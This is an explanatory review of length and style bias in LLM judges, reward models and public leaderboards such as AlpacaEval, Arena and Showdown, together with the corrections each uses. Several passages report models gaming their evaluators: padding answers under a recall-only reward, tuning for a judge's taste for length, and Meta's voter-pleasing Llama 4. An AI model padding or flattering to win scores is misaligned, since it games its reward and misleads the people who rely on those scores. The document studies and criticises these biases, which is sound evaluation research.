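Training on recall alone makes answers much longer. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained a small model on medical questions, rewarding it only for covering the points on a checklist. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but answers became nearly four times as long, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time.

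Their alternative reward also measures the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. Each checklist point carries one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If three sentences make the same point, each gets a third. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary. With this reward, coverage was 32.5%, answers were only 45% longer than the original model's, and the win rate was 68.0%.

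No human raters took part, and GPT-5.4 scored conciseness as one of five qualities, so people might have been more tolerant of the long answers. But unlike word overlap, this method can distinguish the tenant's padded answer from the thorough one, as long as the checklist includes the extra steps. If the checklist's writer hadn't thought of electric heaters, the sentence about them would count as unnecessary.

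## Language models as judges and length-controlled benchmarks

An LLM judge doesn't need a reference answer or a checklist, so it can credit a useful step that nobody anticipated, but it can also credit extra words. In 2023, researchers found that judges often chose the longer answer, and studies from 2026 report different rates for current judges. The AlpacaEval benchmark now adjusts its scores for length.

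### From human choices to reward models

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) compared language model judges' preferences for length with people's. They had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large.

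The longer posts may simply have been better. Saito and colleagues therefore turned to a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot conversations. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer text, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one. The paper's measure of verbosity bias is the difference between two error rates, where an error is any verdict that differs from the person's:

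verbosity bias = error rate when people chose the shorter text − error rate when people chose the longer text

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. A score of 0 is supposed to mean no bias, but a judge that ignores length can score above 0. Suppose the longer text is better in 70% of pairs, and a person and a judge each pick the better text 80% of the time, independently and without regard to length. The judge will disagree with 42% of the person's choices of a shorter text and 26% of their choices of a longer one, which gives a score of 0.16. These rates differ because the person is wrong more often when they choose the shorter text. GPT-4's true bias may therefore have been smaller than 0.328.

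People in this dataset also tended to prefer longer texts, and Saito and colleagues suggest that the judges may have learnt this preference from similar training data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* provides some evidence for this. In 14 commonly used preference datasets, the answers raters chose were generally longer than the ones they rejected. Ten reward models also scored answers that GPT-4 wrote with a prompt for concise answers, no special prompt, or a prompt for detailed answers. All ten gave the concise answers the lowest average score and the detailed answers the highest.

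A reward model could learn to favour length even if no rater cared about it. If the chosen answers are longer because they cover more, rewarding length will improve the model's predictions, and it may then reward padding too. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a theoretical paper from 2026, shows that the same can happen in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chat model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The paper proposes adding ties to the training data, because a tie between a long answer and a short one is evidence that length alone deserves no reward.

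Developers also use language model judges to label training data, which can pass the preference on to new models. Saito and colleagues paid about 5 cents for each GPT-4 verdict and estimated that a human verdict would cost about 75 cents.

### Rewrites that people liked less

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models favour length about as much as people do, as they would if they had only copied people's preferences. For each of 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to be longer while changing "nothing else", and then shortened the longer version. The test compared the two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues recommend.

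Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with people more about length than about most of the other features tested, which included jargon and flattery.

The rewrites changed content and wording as well as length. In the paper's illustration, a 10-word sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a 41-word one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and "muscular fortification". People may have disliked the stilted wording more than the length.

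The human figure comes from majority votes by three people on each pair, excluding ties and three-way splits. It corresponds to 30 of 89 pairs. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so people did lean towards the shorter version overall, but they seldom agreed about individual pairs. On average, 71.9% of the votes on a pair matched the majority. Random voting would give 75% without ties, and about 71% if ties were as common as votes for each answer.

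Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by retraining them on 1,000 extra pairs in which GPT-4o had lengthened the rejected answer. The models then chose the longer version about 45% of the time, much closer to the human rate, but their disagreement with the human majority on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Disagreement may have fallen so little because the human majorities were themselves largely accidental, which would prevent any model from matching them closely.

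The study also complicates the idea that reward models get their preference for length from human choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data used to train these four models, the link between length and human choice was about the same as on the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards shorter answers. The models must have either exaggerated a weak pattern in the data or inherited the preference from the language models they were built on. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, found that length bias persisted in five high-quality reward models, including the best available.

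### Desirability and information mass

Judges may choose longer answers because those answers contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the quality that determines a win rate into desirability and information mass. Desirability is how acceptable an answer is regardless of its length, based on things like correctness, consistency and politeness. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length.

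To measure information mass, the researchers turned each instruction and answer into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then calculated entropy, which is higher when the lists vary in more independent ways:

information mass = entropy of instructions and answers together − entropy of instructions alone

The first experiment varied desirability while keeping information mass nearly constant. GPT-4 wrote answers that were deliberately biased, illogical, toxic or full of broad and unrelated detail, and judged them against its ordinary answers. Each of these types won far fewer than half of its comparisons, while answers written to be logical or relevant won more than half. Pasting the same answer three times also lowered its win rate, so a higher word count alone didn't make GPT-4 prefer an answer.

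The second experiment varied information mass. On AlpacaEval's questions, GPT-4's ordinary answers averaged 373 words. Detailed answers averaged 488 words and won 65.8% of comparisons with the ordinary ones, while concise answers averaged 112 words and won 16.0%. The paper concludes that length affects verdicts mainly because longer answers contain more information.

That conclusion is plausible, but the second experiment doesn't establish it, because length and information mass rose together. Another problem is that entropy measures variety, not usefulness. Answers full of unrelated detail had about the same information mass as ordinary ones, though a reader would learn less about the question from them.

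The study also had 25 people who worked in technology or research judge the same answers. They chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8% of the time, so they penalised brevity slightly more than GPT-4 did. The raters in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues preferred the shorter version, but they were comparing two versions of one answer, the longer of which was meant to add nothing. The raters here compared answers written to cover different amounts of detail. The two results are compatible because people can like detail and dislike padding. A judge that treats detail and padding alike will therefore agree with people in only one of the two studies.

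### Conflicting results in 2026

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges separately on padding and on missing content. For the padding test, a model expanded answers to 50 questions from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The table gives the scores for three prompts.

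| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning and rubric, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the plain prompt, three judges favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one. With 50 pairs, a judge that chose at random and never declared a tie would often score anywhere between −0.28 and +0.28. Claude's preference for the shorter answer could therefore be chance, but the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too high for that. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was the shorter text. Soumik scored these by true length, so the figures measure a preference for the longer text, whether or not it was the padded version.

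For the other test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182. With the plain prompt, all five judges, including those that didn't favor padding, chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Asking for reasoning made Claude and GPT-4o choose longer answers more often. The rubric may have contributed, since two of its five criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning. Yet Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 58.0% with the plain prompt to 69.5% with reasoning and the rubric.

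Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges and got a very different result. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The 21 included all five of Soumik's judges, so differences between models can't explain the conflict. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the strongest preference for length in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.0011.

The correlations are surprisingly close to zero. With 2,391 comparisons, even a judge that ignored length would often show a correlation larger than 0.01 in either direction by chance. If the better models in MT-Bench also wrote more, a fair judge would show a clear correlation too. The calculation may have cancelled out some of the effect. Each pair appeared in both orders, and if the length difference came from only one order while the verdicts came from both, a consistent preference for length would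 count once as positive and once as negative.

Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their single prompt and measure. They also turned off built-in reasoning in seven models. Turning it off may have reduced length effects in those models, since reasoning prompts increased them in GPT-4o and Claude in Soumik's test, but it can't explain the result for Llama.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found a large effect of length when judges compared summaries. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V3.1 and one of the four summarisers, GPT-OSS 120B. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, even though winners were on average only 13 to 14 words longer than losers. The correlation between the length gap and the verdict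 was 0.25, more than 20 times the highest figure in the 21-judge audit.

The researchers then limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. A program counted the words and sent the summary back for revision until it was within 10% of the target. The average difference in length between winning and losing summaries fell to about one word, and the longer summary won about 57% of decided pairs. The correlation fell to 0.16.

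A judge is unlikely to notice one extra word, so the remaining effect probably comes from something that correlates with length, such as an additional fact or the style of a particular model. The drop from 74% to 57% can't be attributed entirely to length bias, because shortening a summary usually removes information, and that information may have justified some of the longer drafts' wins. No people judged the summaries, so the study can't show how much of the original preference was justified.

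With length controlled, the order of the summaries had a large effect. When Zarei and colleagues swapped two summaries, judges that had to pick a winner reversed their verdict on up to 53% of pairs. In most settings, they favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. The judges may have relied on position because the summaries were now hard to tell apart. Letting the judges declare a tie and having them analyse each summary before comparing the two reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%, compared with a version of the test with neither change.

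If people had judged the same pairs, their disagreements with the judge could show whether it chose longer answers more often than they did. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 400 pairs, choosing the longer answer in 240 and the shorter one in 160. It has then chosen the longer answer in 80 more pairs than people did. This difference doesn't depend on how often people preferred long answers, because pairs where both made the same choice cancel out. But it wouldn't show that length was the reason, since the judge might have given more weight to the extra content than people did.

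Differences between the tasks partly explain the conflict. In a short summary, a few more words can add another fact from the article. MT-Bench includes mathematics and programming questions, where a wrong answer usually loses regardless of its length. Soumik's judges treated padded answers, which were meant to contain no new facts, very differently from truncated ones, which had lost useful content.

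The measures also differ, because a win rate counts how often the longer answer wins, whether by 10 extra words or 500, while a correlation gives large gaps in length more weight. If judges respond to the first 50 extra words but not to the next 500, the longer answer may win most comparisons while the correlation with the number of extra words stays low. A padding score of +0.44 is easier to compare with a win rate, since it means the longer answer wins 72% of the time when there are no ties, which is close to the 74% for summaries.

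Zarei and colleagues found a strong effect when answers differed by 13 to 14 words, while GPT-4o was neutral in Soumik's test, where the gap averaged more than 100 words. The content of the extra words and the initial length of the answers probably matter more than the number of extra words.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, each model answers 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate.

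AlpacaEval's developers randomised the order of the answers from the start but didn't control for length, because people in their data had shown a similar preference for longer answers. This was reasonable while the benchmark was a tool for developing one model. Once it became a public leaderboard, according to Dubois and colleagues, models could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

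Their correction starts with a formula that predicts the judge's verdict on each instruction:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a sum of 0 gives 50%.

The model term is the difference in strength between the tested model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline than others, and that models differ in how much they benefit from this. The length term is:

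length term = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model go with length. The tanh function makes each extra stretch of text count for less than the one before. A difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and no difference can give more than 1. If the two answers are equally long, the term is 0.

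The fitting takes two steps. A regression on all the models together estimates how hard each instruction is. A separate regression for each model then estimates its strength, its φ and its sensitivity to difficulty. Because each model has its own regression, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to 0, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results. In an invented example with two instructions, a model has a φ of 0.80. Its first answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and its second is the same length.

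| | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Length term | 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.61 | 0.80 × 0 = 0 |
| Instruction term | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| Sum | 0.31 | −0.80 |
| Predicted win probability | 58% | 31% |
| Sum without the length term | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Length-controlled probability | 43% | 31% |

The average falls from 44% to 37%. The correction turns a likely win on the first instruction into a likely loss, without anyone checking whether the extra text was useful.

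### What the correction changes

The correction was meant to make it harder for developers to raise a model's score by asking it for longer answers. Dubois and colleagues tested six models with concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The table gives the win rates of four of them before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise: before | Concise: after | Ordinary: before | Ordinary: after | Detailed: before | Detailed: after |
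|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

The length correction reduced the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's scores with the concise and detailed prompts from 41.4 percentage points to 9.7. Claude 2.1 with the detailed prompt scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with the concise prompt before the correction, but well below it afterwards.

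The correction worked less well for some other models. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. But their scores rose overall, so the ranges shrank relative to the scores, which is how Dubois and colleagues measure the improvement.

The leaderboard changed too. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, while a Mistral model trained by Snorkel, whose answers were nearly twice as long, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues think the developers of some open models had, in effect, optimised them for the judge's preference for length.

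Correcting AlpacaEval's scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). It suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts had depended on length more than Arena users' votes did. Closer agreement with Arena doesn't rule out remaining length effects in the corrected scores, because Arena users may also prefer longer answers.

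A developer could also try to exploit the correction by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that beat the baseline and are about as long as the baseline's. The model then wins whenever lengths are equal and loses whenever its answer is short, so the regression predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

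Because of the penalty, a model that pads every answer equally could keep some of its advantage. If its answers are always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the regression has little variation in length with which to separate the effect of length from the model's strength, and the penalty then favours attributing the wins to strength.

Using a single φ for each model also assumes that length has the same effect on every instruction. On creative prompts, Saito and colleagues found that the effect of length on GPT-4's judgements varied between questions, and argued that this makes length hard to correct for afterwards. Dubois and colleagues tested their method only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English. Separately, equal length may not be the right condition for comparing answers, since length is a mediator and longer answers can contain useful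 content.

### Comparing answers of similar length

Another approach is to compare answers that already have similar lengths. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* introduces AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that replaces AlpacaEval's single baseline answer with five. GPT-4 wrote one for each band of 200 words, from 0–200 up to 800–1,000. AdapAlpaca compares a 350-word answer with the baseline from the 200–400 band.

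The researchers tested GPT-4 with three prompts on both benchmarks. One asked for concise answers, one for detailed answers, and the third, called "Quality Enhancement", for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table gives the win rates as judged by GPT-4 and by people.

| Prompt | AlpacaEval: judge | AlpacaEval: length-controlled | AlpacaEval: people | AdapAlpaca: judge | AdapAlpaca: people |
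|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Quality Enhancement | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

On AdapAlpaca, the judge's win rates were within about 1 percentage point of people's for all three prompts. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rates differed from people's by 7 to 24 points, which the paper treats as evidence that the length correction is unreliable.

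The comparison is a poor test of the correction, which is meant to predict the result if the answers were equally long. The people judging AlpacaEval saw answers of different lengths, so their votes should differ from that prediction. Their votes on AdapAlpaca, where lengths were similar, are a better test. The corrected figures differ from those votes by about 6 points for the concise prompt, 2 for the detailed prompt and 10 for Quality Enhancement. People preferred the Quality Enhancement answers 59% of the time at similar lengths, but the corrected figure was slightly below 50%, which suggests that the correction removed the effect of real improvements along with the effect of length.

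Matching by bands is approximate, because a 210-word answer and a 390-word answer are in the same band. It also depends on GPT-4 writing equally good baseline answers at every length, which may be impossible when a question needs only a sentence.

AdapAlpaca also helps to show how much of the gain from preference training comes from longer answers. DPO lengthened the answers of Tülu 2, a family of open models, and raised the models' win rates. The largest model's average answer grew from 184 words to 267, and its win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. The smallest model's win rate rose by 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement remained when the baseline answers were similar in length to the tested model's, although the gains aren't strictly comparable because the two benchmarks use different baseline answers.

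Matching the lengths of answers can also hide verbosity. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote more than 500 words when asked to decide whether a tweet was offensive. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter one, while people preferred the shorter one. On AdapAlpaca, the rival answer was also more than 500 words long, and GPT-4 and people agreed on the winner. The judge looks better in the second comparison only because the short answer that people preferred is no longer an option.

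## Leaderboards built on human votes

Public leaderboards such as Arena need no judge model, because the people who write the prompts also vote on the answers. Length still affects their rankings, which draw on far more votes than a laboratory study. Arena reported in 2026 that its users had cast more than 82 million votes. Since 2024, its operators have also offered a version of the rankings in which they try to remove the effects of length and formatting.

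### The terms that style control adds

An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit predicts each vote from the difference in strength between the two models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, from August 2024, added the differences between their answers in length in tokens and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

P(A wins) = logistic(A's strength − B's strength + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × list difference + …)

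Each γ is a coefficient that the computer estimates from the votes, along with the models' strengths. The length difference is a proportion:

length difference = (A's tokens − B's tokens) / (A's tokens + B's tokens), then normalised

Dividing the difference in length by the two answers' combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for less when the answers are long. The result is about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. Normalising puts the four features on a common scale, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation, so that their coefficients can be compared.

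Suppose model A's answer has 600 tokens and model B's has 200. The length difference divided by the combined length is 400/800, or 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.25 (an assumed figure), the normalised value is 2. Multiplying by 0.249, the length coefficient from August 2024, gives 0.498. If the models are equally strong and format their answers alike, A's predicted chance of winning is 62% instead of 50%. If A did win 62% of such comparisons, an ordinary ranking would put it about 87 Elo points ahead, while the style-controlled ranking would place the two models level.

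The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of answer length only because relative lengths vary between prompts. If model A writes three times as much as model B on some prompts and the same amount on others, the regression can measure whether A wins more often on the first kind. It pools this evidence across all models to estimate one length coefficient for the whole site, whereas AlpacaEval's correction estimates one for each model. Like any average correction, style control discounts useful text as heavily as padding.

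LMSYS calls its analysis "still observational". It gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The regression would then attribute votes to length that were due to the better reasoning. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting to separate the effect of length from that of reasoning.

### Who rose and fell in August 2024

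LMSYS fitted the votes three times, with different sets of style terms. These are the coefficients:

| Terms in the fit | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

In the fit that included both length and formatting, one standard deviation of extra length was worth about 43 Elo points, and one standard deviation of extra lists about 5. The formatting coefficients were two to four times as large in the fit without length. Long answers tend to have more lists and headings, so the counts of these probably served as a proxy for length in that fit.

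The next table shows what happened to five models' ranks.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2 mini fell 12 places and Claude 3 Opus rose six. Five models shared sixth place before the correction, and a modest change in score could separate them, so some of these moves look more dramatic than they were. Arena has since stopped giving tied ranks.

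Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the formatting control than from the length control, even though length had the larger coefficient. A model's rank depends on both how unusual its style is and how voters respond to that style, so Opus presumably used far less formatting than its rivals.

The shifts were similar on prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, which suggests that style affects votes on more than small talk. GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, Grok-2 mini fell from 5th to 13th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

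LMSYS had first asked why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when anecdotes suggested otherwise. The corrected ranking fits the anecdotes better, which is reassuring but doesn't test the correction, because the anecdotes could be wrong. Checking the answers for errors would be a better test.

### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, extended the method to emotional tone. It counted the emojis in each answer and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. It instructed the model to ignore what the user had written.

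Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. These win rates don't adjust for length or model strength, so positive answers may have won for other reasons.

When Arena added tone and emojis to the regression alongside length and formatting, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose noticeably. The Llama model was a version that Meta had tuned to please voters. Its drop suggests that some of its votes were associated with its enthusiastic style, though Arena again warns that better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone.

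Tone control overlaps with situational interpretation but does not measure it. The interpretive answer to the tenant, which opens with "Two weeks without heating must be miserable", would probably count as positive, because Arena's definition of that label includes "supportive". The regression would then discount some of the answer's appeal. But it would treat a sympathetic answer that guesses about the landlord the same as one that sticks to what the tenant wrote, if both have the same tone and format.

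### What Arena corrects for now

Arena still uses style control, according to its *FAQ*. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it, and has released the full history of both versions.

Style control appears to be the default for text, vision and documents. In August 2025, Arena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, because style affects votes on search answers differently. Arena would have had little reason to announce this if ordinary fits were already the default. The changelog runs to late October 2026 and lists no return to style control for search. It also has no entry adding tone or emojis, so the default correction seems to cover only length and formatting.

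The exception for search also shows a weakness in the method. If voters respond to style differently when they want search results, they may also do so when they want code or emotional support, and a single coefficient averages over these differences.

In May 2026 Arena added two more terms, for biases unrelated to length. It had begun turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two random models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. The second effect may partly reflect better answers. LMArena (2025) had already found that Gemini models did better in conversations where the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Someone choosing a model for a new conversation would want that advantage removed, but someone in the middle of a chat might not.

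The effect of style control on the order of today's models is less clear. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* reproduces the rankings from 12 June 2025 with and without style control. Style control left the top two models in place. Of four models tied for third, one from OpenAI moved up to 2nd, another from OpenAI slipped to 4th, one from Google fell to 6th and one from xAI fell to 8th. Newer models have since replaced them, so these shifts don't show which models gain or lose in late 2026. Voters' response to style held fairly steady between April and July 2025, according to LMArena, but a model's shift also depends on how its style differs from that of its current rivals. Arena's released history contains the data needed for an up-to-date comparison, and LMArena has published the code that computes the rankings.

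Since July 2026, Arena has published "AutoEval" scores for new models, which come from a reward model trained on its users' votes. Arena says this produces a ranking in under an hour, and that it labels these scores and updates them once enough people have voted. Until then, the scores could exaggerate voters' taste for length, as the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested appeared to do. Arena also began ranking models by the factual accuracy of their answers that month, according to its *Product Changelog*. Readers can use this ranking to spot a model that is popular but unreliable, which they can't do with any style term.

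### Length on Scale AI's Showdown

Showdown, a second leaderboard with different users, which Scale AI launched in September 2025, showed a similar pattern. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. If an answer's side of the screen doesn't affect the votes, the other 13% were ties.

These are raw win rates, so they combine the effect of length with differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the top model before any correction. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the one it was compared with may have been a refusal or a failed attempt. But voters still preferred longer and more heavily formatted answers in Scale AI's regression, which accounts for the strength of each model.

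The regression has terms for length, formatting, loading time, and whether a model is the one the user was already talking to. This table shows how six models rank with each style control alone and with all three combined.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
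| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Controlling for response length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Scale AI concludes that their original positions were partly due to a "user bias for longer responses". The drops show that the models' higher rankings were associated with response length, but they don't show that voters were biased.

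The two leaderboards also use the same name for different length corrections. Scale AI's Showdown uses the plain difference in tokens, while Arena uses the proportional difference. On Showdown, the length difference between answers of 6,000 and 2,000 tokens is ten times that between answers of 600 and 200, while on Arena the two are equal. A model that writes very long answers to hard questions could therefore lose more from the correction on Showdown, depending on the fitted coefficients.

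o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 9th to 5th when the ranking controlled for formatting alone. The API Scale AI used for o3 didn't always return formatted text, and Scale AI chose not to ask for it. The low ranking fairly reflected what a developer would get from o3 without special instructions, but one line in the prompt requesting formatting might have changed it.

Showdown's voters are also an unusual group. Nearly 89% have a college degree, and their median age is 31. About 60% of participants voted three times or fewer, so a few frequent voters didn't decide the result.

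### Does waiting make an answer look better?

Scale AI found that answers that took longer to load did better, even after controlling for length and formatting. It suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but adds that a factor it didn't measure could be responsible.

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested whether answers win more votes when they take longer to arrive. They studied compar:IA, an Arena-like site run by the French Ministry of Culture. The companies that host the models are busier on some days than others, so similar answers from the same model arrive at different speeds. In 324,029 conversations, answers that took longer than usual for their length didn't win detectably more votes. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points when the wait doubles.

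That makes Scale AI's explanation less likely. More probably, slow answers did better because some models spent the time working on the problem. The strength term accounts for a model's average quality, but not for the extra reasoning it does on particular prompts. If that is the reason, controlling for loading time lowers a model's score for answers that were in fact better. The "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons before it answers, fell from 2nd to 7th when loading time was the only control. With all three controls it was 3rd, so the final ranking wasn't much affected.

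The two sites aren't identical, though, and a delay caused by a busy server is different from a model's visible thinking time. Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people who waited 2 seconds for an answer to begin rated it as less thoughtful than did people who waited 9 or 20 seconds. A pause before the first word might still have helped some models on Showdown.

The compar:IA data give little support to the idea that long answers win votes because they take longer to appear.

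The way an answer appeared on the screen affected votes much more than how long it took. From March 2026, when a visitor sent compar:IA an opening prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer, which the visitor watched being written, or show a stored one almost at once. Stored answers won only 22% of decisive votes against new ones. For the same prompt, showing a stored answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

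The stored answers may have been of lower quality, so Chen and colleagues also compared votes on 265 texts that were displayed both ways. These texts won 57% of decisive votes when visitors watched them being written and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters described the instant versions as less complete, and more often called them superficial or incorrect.

Both answers had the same text, so neither could be less complete than the other, and this is another case where people's stated reasons are a poor guide to their choices. Chen and colleagues can't yet say why the instant answers lost. Voters may have thought that less work went into them, or may have found text easier to follow when it appeared gradually. The experiment also covers only opening prompts that someone had sent before.

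When the first exchange took twice as long, visitors were 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. Votes didn't capture this main drawback of waiting, because a comparison between two answers can't measure it if both were slow.

### Tuning a model for voters

A developer who knows what voters like can train a model to produce it. The best-known case is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. The version on Arena was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena later said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons for inspection, added the publicly downloadable version to the leaderboard, and promised to change its rules.

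In a podcast interview that Willison quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the released version ranked lower because it had no tuning of that kind. Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its Arena score would have downloaded a different model from the one people had voted for.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the problem went beyond one company. According to the paper, some developers tested several versions privately and reported only the scores they liked. It also says that makers of proprietary models got far more of the site's data than makers of open ones, which made it easier to fit their models to Arena's prompts and voters, and that Arena made its rankings less reliable by removing many models without telling their developers. Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that some of the paper's researchers were from Cohere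 Labs. Cohere's models compete on Arena, so the company had an interest in the outcome.

Private testing can raise a score through luck or through selection for style. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 Elo points. If a company tests ten equally good versions and reports only the best score, that score will be about 17 points too high on average. If the versions differ in length or warmth, the winner may score highest because voters really do prefer its style, whether or not its advice is better.

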